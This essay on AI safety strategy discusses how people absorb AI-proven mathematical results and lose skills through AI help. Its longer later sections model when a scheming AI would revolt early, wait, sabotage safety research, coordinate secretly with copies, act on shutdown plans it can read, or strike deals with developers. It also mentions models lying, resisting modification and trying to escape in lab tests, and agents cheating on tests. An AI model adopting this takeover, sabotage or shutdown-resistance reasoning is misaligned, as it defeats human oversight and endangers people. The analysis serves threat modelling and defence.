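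People can benefit from many things they don't understand. A good lock protects a family that doesn't know how it works, and patches to Firefox protect people who have never heard of the flaws being fixed. If a computer has checked a proof that a program never releases a file without the right key, the program is equally secure whether or not its owners can follow the proof. Studying the proof would also take time that they could spend checking something else.

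Understanding therefore matters least when people have checked a product completely and expect to keep using it in the same way, and more when conditions change. If the family replaces the door, they will need a locksmith, and they can usually find one other than the burglar. But the AI may be the only one who can repair the tools a company uses to guard against it.

### What mathematicians did with the AI proofs of 2026

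In 2026, AI solved many famous mathematical problems, and computers often checked the proofs before anyone understood them. Mathematicians therefore received finished products they could trust, but had to work out how to understand them on their own.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Roughly, it held that if such a map never sends two very close points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with help from the AI model Claude Fable. It sends three different points to the same place, as anyone can confirm with a short calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the same day.

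The formula seemed miraculous because 1,299 quantities all had to cancel to zero. A day later, the mathematician Terence Tao explained most of why it works in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), building on geometric explanations that had already appeared. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. A small change to an input can't swap its factors, so inputs that are close together still give different outputs.

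The inputs also had to form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that they do if the map is restricted in the right way, but he didn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Even so, he could now derive the counterexample step by step, not just confirm that it worked. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried a different approach and explained only which combinations of variables appear in the formula, not the numbers that multiply them.

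People also quickly simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were easier to follow, though they didn't try to get the fastest algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version and explained some of the result's limits. For example, it gives no faster way to find the shortest route through a set of cities, because turning that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow saw this limit without having verified the proof. By late November, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, was outlining the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation now existed.

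Stefan Szeider found another limit, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem is important in theory, but the algorithm has no practical advantage over exhaustive search, and people learned this by studying how it worked.

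On 6 November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it had used an unreleased Anthropic model to settle a major question about quantum computers. Two days later, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he didn't yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. Other experts did, and four of them had already written an exposition. They may have had more than two days to study it, since PSI had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks earlier.

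Aaronson did understand what the theorem meant. When another computer scientist announced that it had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, Aaronson explained that it ruled out only one kind of quantum speedup and didn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. He could explain this because he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this kind of speedup didn't exist and had worked out the consequences years before. People can thus know how to use a result whose proof they can't follow, provided they understand the subject around it.

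### Results that were harder to absorb

OpenAI released 372 major results on 6 October. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had spent much of her career trying to prove. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. OpenAI's Astra model combined claims from all over the paper to give her a clear statement of what one part of the construction achieved. This was only her first evening with the proof, but it shows how an expert might need AI to understand what AI has produced.

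AI help can make that work very fast. In late August, Anthropic posted a proof about percolation, the study of how randomly placed links join up into clusters. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ahmed Bou-Rabee, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed the proof with AI help and extended it to a related kind of percolation in a day. He considered the proof brilliant but thought the big breakthrough had come in 2024, when Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan reduced the problem to a simpler one. Kozma wouldn't comment on the proof until Anthropic published a version that people could read. Bou-Rabee's extension is good evidence that he had learned something useful, but not that he could have extended the proof without AI.

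The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined took longer to assess. It is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A week after OpenAI announced it, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still checking that its formal definitions matched the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. By 25 November, they could say what OpenAI had proved, but they were still planning meetings to help physicists understand it.

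In these cases, people needed between a day and a few weeks to produce a useful explanation, and more than a month for the hardest proof. Tao, Bou-Rabee and Moshkovitz all used AI. These were famous results, though, and many experts were eager to explain them. Most other results won't get as much attention. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest them all.

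Thurston saw a milder version of this problem early in his career, when he proved many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) and other mathematicians began to leave the field. His papers were hard to learn from, and people were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and the field grew. A productive AI could likewise increase or reduce what people know about a subject, depending partly on how much work goes into explaining its results.

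AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI, drew on more than 600 survey responses for *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which proposes separate rules for papers that nobody yet understands. Under its proposal, AI companies should fund efforts to understand these papers, but mathematicians should direct those efforts. This independence would be even more important with a possible schemer, because it might leave out of its explanations whatever people could use against it. Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics, already labels papers by how much of them people understand. It labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* "some parts".

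People may also lose what they would have learned by solving a problem themselves. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote in an August essay, which *Quanta* quotes, that his failed attempts on the percolation problem gave him dozens of ideas he later used elsewhere. A finished proof doesn't provide those ideas, even if people eventually understand every line.

### What AI help does to people's skills

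*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Anthropic researchers on how AI help affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The programmers with AI help scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill overseers would most need to repair an AI's work. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

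Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it typically scored below 40 percent. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, typically scored 65 percent or more, about as well as the programmers without AI. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of working, and only a few people followed each one. The programmers who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure the effect of months of AI help.

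An earlier experiment did control what kind of help people got. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' input and avoided giving away the answer. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

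The tutor prevented most of the harm, but its large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. A company could similarly overestimate its engineers' understanding if it judged them by how well they worked while using the AI.

Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, overseers may need to practise working without AI to keep their skills.

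None of these studies tested alignment researchers. The participants were learning a new programming library, school mathematics or a visual skill, while an alignment team would include experts who want to know why a result holds. The mathematicians show that such experts can learn a lot with AI. But a team under pressure to finish would have good reason to delegate, as some of the programmers did, because that was the quickest way to complete the task.

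### Illusions of understanding

People may also fail to notice that they don't understand something. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less.

"Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research" describes several ways AI tools could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may think they understand a subject deeply because a tool gives them good answers about it. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. They may also treat the tool as objective and overlook the assumptions it takes from its developers and data. If many scientists rely on similar tools, a whole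 field could narrow without anyone in it noticing.

The second illusion could easily arise in alignment research. A company that read only the ten success rates Chen and colleagues reported in August might conclude that the agents had worked on alignment as a whole, when they had worked only on failures that benchmarks could already measure.

Messeri and Crockett's paper is a warning based largely on earlier research, so it doesn't show how common these illusions are among scientists who use AI. There is good evidence of them in other settings. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. In the Turkish experiment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't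 think they had learned less.

An illusion of understanding could be more dangerous than ignorance. Engineers who know they don't understand a detector will probably be cautious about using it on a new model, but if they wrongly think they understand it, they may use it confidently where it fails.

### Whether written explanations help

One remedy is to make the AI explain its work. Chen and colleagues required their agents to write short papers, and an AI monitor rejected any paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the experiment.

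These papers are useful because a repeatable method is much better than unexplained network weights. But the monitor could only compare the paper with the code. Suppose an agent writes that its method makes a model more honest by teaching it to check its beliefs. The method does work, but the real reason is that many sentences in the training examples begin with "I'm not sure". The description of the code is accurate and the score is genuine, but anyone who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the method to work on confident lies.

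A company could find out whether its write-ups convey understanding by testing the people who read them. It might make ten changes to a method, such as removing half the training data or using a larger model, and ask engineers to predict which changes will stop it from working. If engineers who have read the write-up get eight right and engineers who have seen only the code get five, the write-up probably taught its readers something. If both groups get five but the readers are much more confident, the write-up has only made them feel that they understand the method.

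The engineers should also have to rebuild the method with the AI switched off. Asking the AI more questions would be a poor substitute, because a scheming AI could give explanations that were correct for every case the company was likely to test. Questions could help a lot if the AI were honest, as they seem to have helped some of the programmers.

### How far alignment research resembles mathematics

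When Tao set out to explain the counterexample, he already knew it was correct, so a mistake in his explanation would have done little harm. Alignment researchers will often lack this advantage because their explanation is part of the evidence. Engineers can't test a detector on every future model, so their confidence in it depends on their explanation of why it works.

A theorem also stays true, whereas a finding about one AI model may not apply to the next. Mathematicians can take ten years to understand the Unique Games proof and lose nothing by the delay, but a company that takes two years to understand how its current model represents deception may no longer be using that model. A company may let only a small team see research on its unreleased models, while mathematicians anywhere can study a published proof.

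In other ways, alignment research may be easier to understand. Most of what AI agents have produced so far resembles work people already know. Researchers can also test an explanation by experiment. If they think a lie detector works because lying produces a particular signal, they can suppress that signal in a model that lies and see whether the detector misses the lies.

Much depends on whether the same alignment principles will keep applying to new models. Engineers steer every new kind of rocket using the same laws of motion. If alignment turns out to have similarly lasting principles, people could learn them once, perhaps from an AI, and apply them to each new model themselves. If every generation of models needs new techniques, people will have to keep learning them as fast as AI produces them. The mathematicians were already struggling to keep up after a few months, even though their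 old theorems still held.

A company has to act before it knows which of these is true, and it can't understand everything its AI produces. It could insist on understanding the tools that monitor the AI, and accept tested products for most other work. For example, it could require that two engineers be able to rebuild each monitoring tool without AI help before relying on it. Some good tools would go unused for months, but the company could still repair the ones it used if it had to shut the AI down.

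## Whether growing human strength would push the AI to act early

If the optimists are right, the AI's own work reduces its chances of ever taking control. In the running example, the patches alone would cut the model's chance of winning a conflict (*p*) from 2 percent to 1.2 percent. A schemer that foresaw this would have a reason to act early, by making a bid for power or openly resisting sooner than it otherwise would. Work that made people stronger could therefore start a conflict.

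Declining states have faced a similar choice, and political scientists have studied when they decide to fight.

### Why rivals usually have something better than war

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that rational states should therefore almost always have some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this bargaining model to AI. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the stakes. The winner takes whatever is left, so war is worth this much to the AI:

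0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

War is also worth 0.4 to the humans, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. If one side would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the stakes, both sides prefer peace as long as that side's share is between:

*p* × (1 − *d*) and *p* × (1 − *d*) + *d*

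The range is always *d* wide, so if war would destroy anything, some split is better for both sides than fighting. If the AI had only a 5 percent chance of winning the same war, it would accept any share above 4 percent, and the humans would rather give it as much as 24 percent than fight.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that each side knows things it can't safely or believably reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining Japan's war plan to them would have helped them defeat it.

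A schemer would have a harder time than Japan because its overseers may not know there is a dispute, and if it told them how it might win, they could close that route and retrain it. It would also have to guess at defences they may be hiding. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about their chances of winning more than human rivals do, since they have never fought before and AI abilities are hard to measure. An AI that overestimated its chances might therefore revolt even when it was almost certain to fail.

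The other reason for war is that neither side can be sure the other will keep an agreement. This is the main problem when one side is growing stronger.

### Which side is declining

In Goldstein's account, humans are the declining side. He expects AIs about as powerful as humans to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power, and as AIs help build better AIs. An AI might promise to be content with its present share, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

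If AI work strengthens the overseers faster than the AI, the AI becomes the declining side, but the problem of broken promises remains. A company might promise never to erase a model's goals, but it could break that promise with few consequences once it has better detectors and tighter security. Fearon points out that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it may fear the peace it will have to accept later. For a scheming AI, the equivalent of accepting that peace could be retraining.

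Powell works out how large the shift in power has to be. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight when:

expected fall in its chance of winning × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, the AI's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points before it has a reason to fight. An AI with a 5 percent chance can't lose that much, so it would have no reason to fight if the humans were willing to make it a good enough offer. But a conflict with a weak AI that people could switch off would destroy far less than 20 percent. If it destroyed only 1 percent, a fall of just over one point would be enough, and an AI whose chance was about to drop from 5 to 3 percent might prefer to fight.

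Powell's calculation also assumes that the two sides make each other offers. A company that doesn't know its model is scheming won't offer it anything, so a conflict could happen even if both sides would make concessions to avoid it.

### When declining states fight

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes the reasoning behind such wars as "better now than later". A state has more reason to fight if it expects a large and permanent loss of relative power, and perhaps if it expects to lose that power quickly. A rapid decline leaves it less time to build up its forces, find allies or come to terms with its rival. In the mid-1930s, Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which Levy considers critical to its choice of appeasement. Israel's leaders had more reason to attack Egypt after it bought Czech arms in 1955, because they believed another war was inevitable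 and had failed to get weapons from France or the United States.

A limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it takes the rival past an important threshold. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons. For a schemer, such a threshold might be a new detector that could reveal its goals, or a fixed date for its retraining. Many small patches might reduce its chances by just as much, but they would give it more time to look for a way out.

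Gradual change doesn't prevent conflict on its own. Powell describes Fearon's 1996 proof about two states bargaining over land that also gives military strength. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight, because the weakening state always keeps enough to make peace at least as good as war. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. Slow progress in security would therefore reassure a forward-looking AI only if it got something it valued for continuing to cooperate. If it got nothing, it would expect its position to keep weakening and might act at the start.

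The comparison with states also suggests that an early revolt is unlikely while the AI is weak. Levy finds that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing, because they would probably lose. He names Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, he says that a state far stronger than a growing rival also has little reason to hurry. The pressure to act early should therefore be strongest for an AI between these extremes, which has a real chance of winning now but a much smaller one later.

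This is less reassuring about an AI than about a weak state, because the AI could have much less to lose by fighting. A state that avoids war usually survives, even if it has to accept worse terms, while a model that cooperates may soon be obsolete.

### Acting now or waiting

A choice between two periods shows how these considerations fit together. Let winning be worth 1 to the AI, and let a failed attempt be worth 0. The AI can act now, with a chance *p*₀ of winning, or it can wait. If it waits, there is a chance *s* that its developer hasn't replaced it by the second period. It can then either act, with a chance *p*₁ of winning, or keep cooperating, which is worth *c*:

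acting now = *p*₀

waiting = *s* × (the larger of *p*₁ and *c*)

Suppose *p*₀ is 5 percent, *s* is 0.9, and the AI values continued cooperation as much as a 1 percent chance of winning. If the AI expects better defences to reduce its chance to 3 percent, waiting is worth 2.7 percent, so it should act now. If it expects its chance to rise to 20 percent, waiting is worth 18 percent, so it should wait.

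The AI has other options. Its overseers might offer it a deal worth 10 percent, which would raise the value of waiting to 9 percent and make cooperation better than revolt. Or it might quietly sabotage their safety work, for reasons the third group of critics have already given. Suppose sabotage would keep its later chance at 8 percent, but with a 10 percent risk that someone exposes it and it gets nothing. Waiting is then worth:

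0.9 × 0.9 × 8 percent ≈ 6.5 percent

This is better for the AI than revolting now.

| What the AI expects | Value of waiting | Best choice when acting now is worth 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls to 3% | 2.7% | Act now |
| Its chance rises to 20% | 18% | Wait, then act |
| Its overseers offer a deal worth 10% | 9% | Cooperate |
| Sabotage keeps its chance at 8%, with a 10% risk of exposure | 6.5% | Sabotage, then act |

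With these numbers, the AI should wait if it expects its chance of winning later to be above about 5.6 percent (5 ÷ 0.9). The risk of replacement gives it a reason to act now even if waiting would slightly improve its chance, but a moderate improvement is enough to make it wait.

An AI with very little chance of winning may cooperate even though its position is getting worse. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 percent (*p*₀) to 0.1 percent (*p*₁). If continued cooperation is worth 1 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 percent, and revolt is still the worse choice. Growing human strength pushes the AI to revolt early only if its chance of winning is large enough to begin with.

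The table also shows the humans' risk, since the AI's chance of winning is their chance of losing. An early revolt carries a 5 percent risk of losing. That is bad, but it is lower than the 18 percent risk from an AI that waits to become stronger, and slightly lower than the 6.5 percent risk from one that commits sabotage first. Pushing an AI to act early makes people less safe mainly when it would otherwise have kept cooperating. These figures leave out the serious damage that a failed revolt could still do.

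In the running example, the new access changes the model's decision. With *s* at 0.9, patches without access would make waiting for a later attempt worth about 1.1 percent (0.9 × 1.2). The model would then do better to act in January, when its chance is 2 percent, unless it valued continued cooperation at more than about 2.2 percent. If it expects the access to raise its later chance to 3 percent, waiting is worth 2.7 percent and it has no reason to act early. The trust that the critics warn about could thus keep a scheming model from acting early. But the company would face a larger risk later, so preventing an early revolt is a poor reason to grant the access.

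All of this assumes that the AI knows its chances of success and how they are changing. An AI that is helping to build the defences may have a good idea, while one that works on unrelated code may not notice the change. Overseers could also install some defences without telling the AI, though if it learned that they did this, it might expect its chances to fall even when it couldn't see why.

### When a successor counts as survival

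We have assumed so far that the AI gets nothing of value if it is replaced, but an AI with goals for the wider world might benefit if its successor shared those goals.

Suppose that in the case where the AI's chance falls to 3 percent, a replacement would have a 50 percent chance of sharing its goals and a 50 percent chance of taking control. The 10 percent chance of replacement then raises the value of waiting by 2.5 percentage points (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), from 2.7 to 5.2 percent. The AI now narrowly prefers to wait, even though its own chance is falling.

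Redwood Research suggests changing major elements of training, such as the data, between successive models, so that misaligned generations are less likely to share goals. This would make it harder for them to help each other, but it would also give the earlier model less reason to wait. An early model with no chance of winning might then become more willing to make a deal. A stronger one might revolt, so developers would do better to start varying the training while their models are still weak.

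### Why certain success hides the question of timing

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will tend to seize control unless people have aligned it well or constrained it sufficiently. In this model, the AI earns one unit of reward at every step as long as it is running. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor *γ*, so a *γ* close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future. While it cooperates, humans may shut it down at any step with probability *k*. If it confronts them, it pays a cost *C*, misses one step of reward and can then run forever:

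value of cooperating = 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *k*))

value of confronting = *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*

If *γ* is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps' worth of reward, and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses by confronting. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. A less patient AI, with a *γ* of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown per step, would give up only about 3.7. With a *γ* of 0.5, the AI wouldn't confront humans even if it lost no reward by doing so and faced a 50 percent risk of shutdown at every step.

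These results explain why the risk of replacement could make an AI want to take control, but they can't show when it would try, because Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the cost never changes. In the two-period choice, this would set both *p*₀ and *p*₁ to 1. Waiting would then expose the AI to shutdown without improving its chance of success, so it should confront humans immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or less costly.

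The answer changes a great deal if attempts can fail. Suppose a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown and the far-sighted AI's confrontation cost is 1. The AI then needs about a 52 percent chance of success before confrontation is better than cooperation, because 0.52 × 99 − 1 is about 50, which is roughly what cooperation is worth. If its chance is 5 percent, confrontation is worth only about 4, so the same AI that would certainly revolt in Saklakov's model has a strong reason to keep working.

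The AI would have less reason to wait if shutdown were close. At a 50 percent risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth only about 2 units, so even a 5 percent chance of success makes revolt worthwhile. A company that announces it will retire a model next week might therefore be in more danger than one that is slowly improving its security. The planned retirement could provoke an attempt even if the model's chance of winning had not changed.

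Saklakov adds that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans and both sides know it, the humans have a reason to shut it down first. Political scientists call acting on fear of an imminent attack preemption, which is different from acting on fear of a long decline. Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

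Overseers who suspect a model of being misaligned should be careful about what it can learn. If they discuss shutting it down on a system it can read, they give it a reason to act at once and time to do so. They can avoid this by removing its access first, if possible, and investigating afterwards.

### What a weak schemer could do instead of revolting

Redwood Research's fictional CoCo-Q limits itself to occasional sabotage, even though it finds several security flaws in its data centre. It could also try to hack the company, run copies of itself without permission, influence employees or work with foreign spies. At a minimum, it could write insecure software or ignore misconduct by a later model it was supposed to monitor. Most of these options would help CoCo-Q only if a later AI takes control and then does something for it. Redwood Research thinks this gives humans an advantage, because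 they can negotiate with CoCo-Q now, while its successor, CoCo-R, doesn't exist yet.

CoCo-Q proposes a deal in which the company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, CoCo-Q would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, reveal the security flaws and explain any secret signals that its copies use to coordinate. It would get some of the money once people had checked part of its work. Most would stay invested until people had much better tools for establishing from the records whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

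Such a deal could give people better safety work and take away the AI's reason to act early. It could also produce the evidence they lacked in the story, where the safety team didn't know whether CoCo-Q was scheming and company leaders saw no reason to slow down.

How large a payment the AI would accept depends on what it wants. An AI that cares about its own comfort, or about a cause such as animal welfare, might value a modest payment almost as much as control of the world. If it wants as much of the universe as possible, money may mean little to it, though even a small share of the universe could be better than its chance of winning by force. But a company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future.

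The company may have little time to make a deal. If AI advances quickly, one model may be so weak that the company can control it without a deal, and the next so strong that it won't accept anything the company can offer.

### Whether the AI could trust the offer

The AI would again have reason to doubt the company's promise, since the company would find it easiest to break the deal after getting what it wanted. An AI isn't a legal person and can't sue. It may forget the negotiation when the conversation ends, while the company keeps the transcript. Developers also train models on false statements and test them in fake situations, so a clever AI might reasonably think the offer is another test.

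Doubts like these mean the company has to offer more. In the two-period example, a deal worth 10 percent made waiting worth 9 percent. If the AI thinks there is only a 50 percent chance the company will pay, waiting is worth 4.5 percent, and revolt, at 5 percent, is again the better choice. The company would have to offer more than about 11 percent to make waiting better. But very large offers could make matters worse, because an AI may find them harder to believe.

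A promise to pay even after the developer has replaced the AI would stop the 10 percent chance of replacement from reducing the deal's value. An offer worth 10 percent with a 50 percent chance of payment would then be worth as much as revolt. A company could make the promise more believable by putting money into the foundation in advance and storing the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) so that someone could run it again later.

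Redwood Research would set up the foundation so that the AI mainly had to trust the foundation's trustees. It also suggests that developers agree never to lie in messages carrying a marker that only they can produce. They could build a record of keeping promises with small deals that pay out immediately. Starting to bargain is risky for a schemer because it may reveal that the schemer has something to hide. Developers could reduce this risk by telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that bargaining alone would not show that a model was misaligned.

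People would also have to trust the AI, which might take the payment and continue with its plans. Since they can't check a promise never to seek power, it makes sense to begin by paying for evidence they can confirm and for security flaws, which they can check on the day the AI reveals them. Redwood Research is "tentatively optimistic" about making promises believable enough, and notes that an AI with money invested in a human-controlled future would have a reason to protect that future.

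Fearon mentions another remedy, in which a rising state gives up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Overseers shouldn't remove patches to reassure a schemer, but they could give up some of their power to harm it, for instance by making it difficult for themselves to delete stored models. A model that cooperated would then face a less bad future, and it would gain no extra access today.

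### Whether a failed attempt would help as a warning

An AI that acted early and failed would reveal the misalignment that years of good behaviour had hidden. CoCo-R's takeover might not have happened if CoCo-Q had first tried and failed to seize the company.

How much this would help depends on what people did next. Suppose an early model has a 5 percent chance of winning if it revolts. If it doesn't revolt, a later model will have a 20 percent chance of taking control. If it revolts and fails, there is some chance that people respond well enough to remove the later danger completely. With a 50 percent chance of a good response, the total risk is:

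5 percent + 95 percent × 0.5 × 20 percent = 14.5 percent

The early revolt then makes people safer on balance. With only a 10 percent chance of a good response, the total risk is about 22 percent, and people would have been better off without the warning. The break-even point is about 21 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would respond well to a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would have to come from a much less capable AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that the world needed a more capable AI to defend against the next one.

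They also point out that models have already lied, resisted modification and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people weren't alarmed. Each incident was easy to dismiss as artificial or rare, and slightly worse ones were no longer newsworthy. Even a disaster may not change this reaction. Covid killed millions of people, and experts couldn't rule out that it had started with a laboratory accident, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world.

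Learning from a failure also requires knowing enough to find its cause. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires and materials. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong.

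This is a good reason not to count on a warning, but a real attempt by a deployed model would be harder to dismiss than a laboratory test. It might leave behind stolen passwords, unauthorised copies or damaged systems that outsiders could examine. People could also stop using the model without understanding the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials had prepared for one. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity.

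An early revolt with little chance of success would be a safer warning, but it may also be easier to ignore. If the early model had only a 0.5 percent chance of winning, its revolt would reduce total risk as long as people had more than about a 2 percent chance of responding well. But an attempt that weak might look like an ordinary software fault, and the developer might fix it without telling anyone.

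If a company just deletes each model that revolts and trains the next one in the same way, it may end up with more patient schemers. Cotra gave a similar warning about penalising every slip. To learn more from a failed revolt, the company would have to suspend closely related models too, and let outside investigators see the records before it trained a replacement.

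## Whether the labour goes to safety or to more powerful AI

A schemer has a reason to act early only if its overseers are getting stronger relative to it, which requires them to put enough of its labour into protecting themselves. They can also use that labour to make the next model more powerful. In the running example, the company's model has been helping to train its successor since December. If most of its labour in the following year goes into the successor, its patches and alignment experiments may fail to keep up with the successor's capabilities, even if they are excellent.

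### The same skills for both jobs

An agent that can work out why a training run failed is useful whether researchers are trying to make a model more honest or better at programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's staff use agents, points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research, mainly because capability results are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems, the best published score rose from about 20 percent when the test came out in 2024 to more than 85 percent, a mark several models had passed by early 2026. Developers can train directly on results like these. Deception and power-seeking are harder to define and score, and a model that recognises a test may behave well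 only during the test. Alignment researchers also have to decide what they want a model to do, for example in an emergency when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

Lermen adds that a model can't fake high performance. That is too strong, since agents often pass coding and cybersecurity tests by cheating. But a developer soon finds out when a program doesn't work, while a model could falsely appear honest for years.

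Some alignment work is also easy to score. In August, Chen and colleagues' agents made progress on ten alignment failures, all of which had benchmarks. Automation helps most with work that a test can measure, and capability research has more such work.

The product of capability research is also a better researcher. Lermen describes the effect with a simple equation, in which *C* is an AI's research ability and *k* is a constant:

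rate of growth of *C* = *k* × *C*

Doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of progress, so ability grows exponentially. Slow experiments, scarce data or a shortage of chips could prevent this in practice. Lermen's paper doesn't measure how much AI speeds up either kind of research. A better researcher can also do better safety work, which drives Carlsmith's safety loop, but some of that work may still have to wait for people.

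### How the slowest part sets the pace

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

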